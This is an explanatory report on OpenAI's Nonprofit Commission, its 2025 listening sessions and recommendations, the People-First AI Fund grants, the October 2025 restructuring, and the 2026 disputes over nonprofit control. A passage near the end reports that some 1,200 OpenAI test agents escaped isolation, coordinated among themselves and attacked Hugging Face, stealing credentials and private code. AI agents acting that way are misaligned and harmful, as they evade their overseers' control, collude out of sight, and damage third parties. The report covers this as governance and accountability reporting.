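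OpenAI has not disclosed whether it paid Zingale. Its announcement, its letter to Bonta and the commission's report don't mention a fee for him or the advisors. The report credits Calvin Kia Abbasi as principal writer and Serena Kirk for community outreach, but doesn't say who paid them. OpenAI presumably covered the commission's expenses, since it had set up the commission. A fee would not prove that OpenAI had influenced Zingale's judgment, but readers had good reason to want to know about one because the report stressed its own independence. OpenAI did disclose his other posts, on the Delta Stewardship Council and as a part-time adviser to Sacramento Advocates.

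OpenAI asked the advisors to help design a "transparent community engagement process", to gather ideas from people working in health, science, education and public services, and to submit findings to the nonprofit's board. It did not ask them to address the disputed questions of whether the nonprofit should keep control of the business and what its assets were worth.

The day after the appointment, Zingale described the commission's purpose in broader terms in an Associated Press interview, carried in AM 590 The Answer's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. He said the commission was interested in putting AI's power "in the hands of everyday people" and the community organizations that serve them. If AI was going to bring either a renaissance or a dark age, he said, he wanted these people to tip the scale. This view suited a commission whose main task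 was to listen, and it was close to his 2020 remark that the best policy comes from the people.

### Three months of listening

The commission started by sending a request for input to a long list of organizations, and OpenAI told Bonta that all the petitioners had received it. The commission then held seven listening sessions and many individual conversations. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organizations over the three months. Its report is dated July 16, almost exactly 90 days after the appointments.

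The commission added that these organizations "represent over 7 million Americans". It gave no calculation, but the figure presumably includes all the members of the unions, religious bodies and other large groups that took part. The commission itself consulted only 500 people, though that is a respectable number for a small team in three months. A union official at a listening session may not know what the union's members think about AI.

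The commission did nearly all of its listening in California. Its report quotes from sessions in the rural north, the Central Valley, Southern California and the Inland Empire, the region east of Los Angeles, and from sessions with an interfaith council and the San Francisco Foundation. The commission acknowledged that AI is a global force and said its work had begun "where our roots run deepest". California was a practical choice for a team with 90 days and Zingale's contacts. It was also where OpenAI most needed goodwill, because Bonta could block the restructuring. Zip Code Wilmington, a coding school, was one of the few participants from Delaware, the other state that could block it.

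In a July Associated Press story that Newsday published, Zingale summarized what he had heard. He said many people were inspired by OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity but felt in the dark about how AI was being developed, and wanted to know "where are the important choices being made and who's making them?" Participants in the sessions also complained that organizations tend to consult communities after the decisions are final. Some were skeptical of the commission itself, and in its report the commission attributed their doubts to a long history of "symbolic inclusion."

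The report's appendix lists about 150 participants, with several repeated, and describes the list as incomplete. The participants include food banks, school officials, clergy, arts groups, many unions and Health Net, a health insurer whose conversion from nonprofit status the January letter had cited as a precedent.

Several groups on the list work on the dangers of advanced AI, including:

- the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend
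- the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop
- The Future Society, which works on AI governance
- Encode AI, an advocacy group for AI safety

The safety groups' presence matters because OpenAI described the assignment mostly in terms of charity, and these groups had reasons to raise different questions. The appendix doesn't separate those who attended a session from those who answered the request in writing, so it is hard to tell how much opportunity each group had to present its views.

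The commission also heard from opponents of the restructuring. Thirteen of the 27 signatories of the January letter appear in the appendix, counting the Economic Security Project through its affiliate. They include the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, whose presidents signed first. The appendix lists six signatories and the Economic Security Project's affiliate consecutively, which suggests that the commission met them together. The opponents' inclusion is good evidence that Zingale did not fill the sessions with OpenAI's supporters.

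Other participants were close to the advisors. The appendix lists the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the United Farm Workers and the union's medical and pension plans. It also lists Lozano's former foundation, College Futures; The California Endowment; and the Kern County branch of Building Healthy Communities, the program the Endowment started when Ross and Zingale were there. With so little time, people naturally called on those they already knew. But these organizations, like many of the others, were also potential recipients of the grants the commission might recommend. Groups that are asked how a rich new funder should spend its money will tend to recommend funding themselves.

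The commission talked to senior engineers and researchers at OpenAI. It described its access to them as "unfettered," praised their humility, and told the board that time spent with them had helped convince it that OpenAI was deeply committed to its mission. The researchers may well have been sincere, but they were not deciding how much of the company the nonprofit would own.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more closely involved in those decisions. Zingale told the Associated Press that the commission had chosen early on not to interact with Altman in any way, to protect its independence, although its report quotes Altman. The rule probably kept Altman from lobbying the advisors in person. But he was a member of the board that would receive their advice, and the rule as Zingale described it did not cover Lehane or the rest of OpenAI's political staff.

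### OpenAI's change of plan in May

The public argument over control of OpenAI continued while the commission worked. On April 23, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit alone would appoint its directors and could remove them at any time. The corporation would need the nonprofit's consent to be sold or to change its mission.

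This did not settle the dispute. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said she would review whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, continued his lawsuit to stop the restructuring. OpenAI had not said how large a stake the nonprofit would get.

OpenAI attributed the change to deliberation, "consultation with civic leaders" and its talks with the two attorneys general. The civic leaders may have included the commission's advisors, but OpenAI did not say so, and the advisors had held their posts for less than three weeks. The attorneys general are more likely to have caused the change because, unlike the commission, they could block the plan.

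OpenAI's May 15 letter to Bonta, a legal defense against the April petition, gives the clearest evidence of how the company used the commission. The first signatory was Ann O'Leary, a lawyer at Jenner & Block who had been Newsom's first chief of staff when Zingale was one of his senior advisers. The letter described the careers of Zingale and each advisor as part of its case that the restructuring would serve the public. It also linked the commission to OpenAI's opponents, saying that the company had recently increased its work with nonprofits and created the commission to further its mission "especially in the face of such detractors."

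In the same letter, OpenAI dismissed the petitioners' claim that it planned to end the nonprofit's control, calling it a misconception. The claim fairly described the December plan, which was still OpenAI's plan when the petitioners wrote. By the time OpenAI answered them, it had conceded much of their main point.

### The argument over independence

Orson Aguilar, the president of LatinoProsperity, had objected to the commission as soon as OpenAI named its members. In a statement to the Associated Press, he called them impressive but said the commission appeared to be "a calculated distraction" from the misuse of charitable assets for private gain. According to the AP story, carried by AM 590 The Answer, California nonprofit leaders who wanted legal action thought the state still had a duty to pause the restructuring and value OpenAI's charitable assets. The assignment OpenAI had published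 supports them, because even excellent advice on grants could not show Bonta whether the nonprofit was giving up something worth far more than it would receive.

Goldman focused on the timing and suggested that the commission might be only partly about philanthropy. OpenAI needed Bonta's approval, and a distinguished group of Californians could help it "shore up credibility" as a charity. Lehane's post about the commission partly supports this reading. He wrote that the board would use the commission's input to shape the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025", when the SoftBank deadline fell. That may only mean that OpenAI wanted its charitable plans ready when the restructuring was complete. OpenAI could have wanted both useful advice and good publicity, but the May letter shows that it was using the commission for publicity before it had received the commission's advice.

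Politico went further, presenting Zingale as part of a political campaign. As Awesome Capital relays it, OpenAI had hired well-connected Democrats to win over California's officials and civic groups, and the listening tour was part of that effort. Politico's illustration shows Zingale with Altman, Lehane, O'Leary and six others. Debbie Mesloh, a consultant and friend of Kamala Harris, had reportedly worked with Lehane's deputy to tell community leaders in advance about "restructuring panels". If the commission was one of these panels, OpenAI's political staff had prepared community leaders for it.

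Politico interviewed about two dozen people, so its reporting deserves some weight, and more than the blog's wording does. The blog's aside that Zingale was traveling the state to "gin up support" looks like its own comment, and nothing else in its summary shows him asking anyone to back the restructuring. The summary also contains no claim that Lehane chose the participants or edited the report.

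The commission answered that it had initiated every engagement itself, "on our terms". This is believable because the participants included many of OpenAI's opponents, whom a company planning a publicity tour would be unlikely to want. The report later supported continued oversight by the attorneys general, which also suggests that the advisors wrote what they thought. OpenAI's board called both the commission and its findings "independent" in its statement on the report.

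That seems a fair description of how Zingale and the advisors worked, but it leaves out how the work came about. OpenAI picked the members, set the subject and the deadline, and could ignore the advice. The commission's existence also helped OpenAI in its dealings with Bonta, whatever the report recommended. Zingale had spent much of his career bringing outsiders into government offices to be heard, and may have seen a chance to do the same at a powerful company. Some of those he heard still looked to the state for a remedy. Aguilar's group and TechEquity, run by Catherine Bracy, both appear in the commission's appendix. Aguilar and Bracy (2025) urged Bonta to keep investigating in *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*, published the same month that the commission delivered its report.

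## The commission's report and what followed, July 2025 to December 2026

*Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, the 35-page report by the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, set out three priorities and made ten recommendations to the board. The first priority was economic opportunity, for which the nonprofit would fund projects such as retraining cooperatives and a trial "AI dividend" in a region where automation had displaced workers. The second was AI literacy, which the commission considered as essential to democracy as voting or free speech. The third was philanthropy in which communities would share decisions that foundation staff usually make.

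Much of the report is too general to act on. It is hard to say, for example, what OpenAI would have to do to turn its nonprofit into a "civic platform". But some of the recommendations were specific enough for an outsider to check:

- an emergency fund, launched quickly and designed with community partners, to keep struggling civic groups going
- guaranteed money for the nonprofit from the for-profit business
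- a fair valuation of the assets that the nonprofit receives or controls
- a written commitment that humans will lead the nonprofit
- term limits for the staff who award grants

The valuation is the surprising item on this list because it was outside the assignment OpenAI gave the commission. But the commission wrote only a couple of sentences about it and did not say who should carry it out. It also gave no dollar amount for the emergency fund, which it described as a stopgap for groups that other funders had abandoned.

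In a chapter on where to spend money, the commission urged the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and support adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to make an AI system misbehave to expose its faults. The testers might include labor and human rights groups as well as technology ethicists. But none of the commission's ten recommendations to the board mentions safety research or testing.

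### The case for nonprofit control

The commission argued that AI is too consequential for the private sector, or any other single sector, to govern alone. It therefore wanted the public to have a legally enforceable way to hold developers to account. OpenAI's nonprofit already provided one, because it answers to two attorneys general. The commission called it the only major AI organization with that kind of accountability and wanted the oversight to continue after the restructuring.

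An attorney general can punish a charity for neglecting its mission but can't run it day to day. The commission therefore wanted directors to owe their highest loyalty to the mission, under strict conflict-of-interest rules, and to report regularly to the public on their progress. It also wanted the nonprofit to have enough guaranteed funding to run its own programs permanently. Without that funding, the nonprofit would have to ask the company for its budget, which would leave it in a weak position to overrule the company.

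The report is weakest on independence. The commission described it as a duty that directors owe, and set no limit on how many of them could also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised nonprofit control in May, so by July the main question was how real that control would be. The commission gave the attorneys general little on this point that they could write into an agreement.

### What Zingale said himself

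All five members signed the report, but Calvin Kia Abbasi was its principal writer, so its phrasing is poor evidence of Zingale's own views. Zingale gave those in an Associated Press interview, which Newsday published when the report came out. He said AI was too important to entrust to the private sector "or even the government sector", and that a nonprofit allowed for "what we call a common sector" in which people could take part democratically. The report uses the same phrase for an arena where the public and private sectors share responsibility for AI. Zingale had worked for three governors, so his distrust of government control is striking, and it fits a little awkwardly with a plan that relies on two state officials for enforcement.

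Besides saying that people felt in the dark about AI, Zingale stressed that the commission had specifically recommended money for theater, art and health. He said OpenAI needed to spend some of its resources on "human to human activities." The idea was probably not his alone, since the commission credits Huerta in its report with the argument that community arts can heal fear and division.

Zingale called the rule about human leadership a serious recommendation and "a sign of the times." The commission justified the rule by arguing that nobody can delegate moral authority over the public's benefit to "non-sentient agents." Adopting it would have required almost nothing of OpenAI. Zingale did not discuss safety research or testing in the interview.

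### The board's reply and the People-First AI Fund

OpenAI's board replied on July 17, the day after the report's date. It thanked the commission and the people it had consulted, and promised a nonprofit that would be "well-resourced, mission-led, and responsive" to communities. It did not adopt any of the ten recommendations or say when it would consider them.

OpenAI partly acted on the emergency fund proposal that same month, when it announced $50 million for nonprofits. It said the effort built on "the spirit of the Nonprofit Commission" and on an event where 1,000 nonprofit leaders had worked with AI. When it launched the fund in September, it again mentioned feedback gathered through the commission, in *A People-First AI Fund*. The OpenAI Foundation said explicitly in *Committing to communities* (2026) that it had started the fund at the commission's recommendation. The $50 million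 was more than double the $23 million in assets that the nonprofit had reported for 2023.

OpenAI accepted applications for a month on a form with four short questions. Nearly 3,000 groups applied, and in December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000. Recipients could spend the money as they liked. Newsday noted that few of the recipients specialized in technology. A youth orchestra organization in Pittsburgh received $90,000, equal to a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to study an app that would record rehearsals and mark the conductor's comments.

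This was close to the fast, trusting style of grantmaking the commission had asked for, but its purpose was different. The commission wanted to rescue civic groups in trouble, while OpenAI asked applicants for projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity and excluded groups with annual budgets under $500,000.

In its announcement of the grants, OpenAI said that Zingale, the former convener, had helped the foundation turn the commission's recommendations into a working fund. The team reviewed every application by hand, together with outside grantmaking experts, advisers and members of the commission, and sent a shortlist to the board for the final decision. OpenAI did not say whether it paid Zingale for this work or how much influence he had over the shortlist.

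The Dolores Huerta Foundation was among the recipients. OpenAI should have said which commission members reviewed applications and whether Huerta stayed out of that decision, but it did not. At least eight other recipients also appear in the commission's list of participants, including Radio Bilingüe and PICO California, a faith-based organizing network. That makes at least nine of 208, so most of the money went to groups with no visible tie to the listening sessions.

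The board itself chose the recipients of the remaining $9.5 million. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, five of the six recipients work in health, including Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for approved drugs. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, trains local reporters to use AI.

The foundation then committed another $50 million for 2026. On October 1, it awarded the money to 163 groups in community services, arts and culture, and local journalism, as it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026). The arts category matches what Zingale had asked for. Applicants had to show an interest in exploring AI but did not have to use OpenAI's products. This counts against a prediction by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the nonprofit would spend most of its money buying OpenAI's services for other nonprofits and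 governments.

Public sources show no role for Zingale in the 2026 round. He is not in Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (June 2026). By then Anna Makanju, who had run global policy at OpenAI, led the foundation's work on AI for civil society. Zingale's work on the fund probably ended with the first grants, although he could have given informal advice that was never made public.

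### The restructuring of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed on October 28, 2025, not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, then worth $130 billion, and would get more shares if the company's value grew more than tenfold within 15 years. In return, the Foundation gave up the old caps on investors' profits. The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but Obsolete argued that the nonprofit would then have received far more under the old arrangement.

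The attorneys general set about twenty paragraphs of conditions. Under the main ones:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, as OpenAI had promised in May.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, or halt the release of a model.
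- The foundation's directors report to the attorneys general twice a year, and company executives do so every quarter.

Much of this matches the commission's principles, especially the continuing oversight, but there is no evidence that the commission caused it. The attorneys general had been negotiating with OpenAI for months and had their own reasons to want these powers. The guaranteed funding is less secure than the commission wanted, because almost all of the foundation's wealth is in shares of one company, which can lose value.

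At the restructuring, the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" (protection against the dangers of AI) but gave no timetable. It later planned to spend at least $1 billion over about a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that, despite its name, the organization is not legally a foundation and so has no minimum payout. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on assets of $130 billion.

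### Is the control real?

Critics accepted that the foundation controlled the company on paper but argued that it would not do so in practice. At the time of the deal, every foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. To remove the company's directors, the foundation's directors would have to vote to dismiss themselves. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" (LAist, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*). Kolter chairs the safety committee, but at least two of its members, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, serve on both boards.

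The company's legal form adds little protection. Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University scholar, explains that a public benefit corporation's board decides for itself how much weight to give the public's interests and what to report.

OpenAI answered, in text preserved by the Longterm Wiki, that the foundation still controls the company, that both have the same mission, and that no one else in the industry has stronger "mission-focused governance". Bonta also defended the deal. The California Attorney General's office said the concessions he obtained ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would come first. He promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, made a better argument for the deal, telling Obsolete that directors who serve on both boards still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general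 can enforce. That protection depends on how willing the attorneys general are to act.

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits that includes Aguilar's and Bracy's groups, asked Bonta to do so. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) said that evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit showed OpenAI's leaders judging the company's structure by how much they stood to gain from it. It also said that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised doubts about who had picked OpenAI's board. The coalition requested an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the foundation's governance was independent enough. The commission had recommended a fair valuation ten months earlier, and much of California's nonprofit sector still did not think one had taken place.

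The critics' case became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, described the attack in its September review. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

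The attack exposed a gap in the October safeguards. The safety committee's strongest power is to halt a release, but these models were still in testing. The committee could perhaps have demanded other precautions, if it had known enough to ask for them.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company as defendants and accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".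 According to him, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

The lawsuit gives some support to the commission's faith in attorneys general, since Bonta did eventually act. But the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary companies, so he could have brought such a case against a developer without a charity as its parent.

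Also in November, OpenAI let four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the program, which resembles the outside testing that the commission had recommended. But OpenAI runs the program, and the assessors are technical specialists rather than the mix of labor and human rights groups that the commission had in mind.

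### The report card

The commission ended its report by asking for a public report card a year later, in which independent authors would judge how well OpenAI and its peers were living up to the promise of AI. The commission suggested five tests. By the end of July 2026, there was no sign that anyone had published the report card. The table compares the tests with the public evidence up to early December 2026.

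| The commission's test | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Has the nonprofit adopted a people-first charter? | No sign of one |
| Has money reached civic groups? | Yes, $100 million over two rounds, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the foundation's stake |
| Do communities have real power over decisions? | Little; commission members and outside advisers helped review the 2025 applications, but the board decided |
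| Has the nonprofit changed how philanthropy works? | Partly; simple forms and unrestricted grants, but no sign of term limits or the rule on human leadership |
| Have other AI companies shown similar integrity? | No published comparison |

Critics did publish the similarly named *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) a year after the October deal. It grades only OpenAI, and it uses the law and the company's agreement with Bonta as its standards, not the commission's tests. On nonprofit control, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

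The agreement had given the foundation a year to add a second director who did not also serve on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics called the timing a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, but Christiano's expertise is relevant to the job. A stronger complaint is that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.
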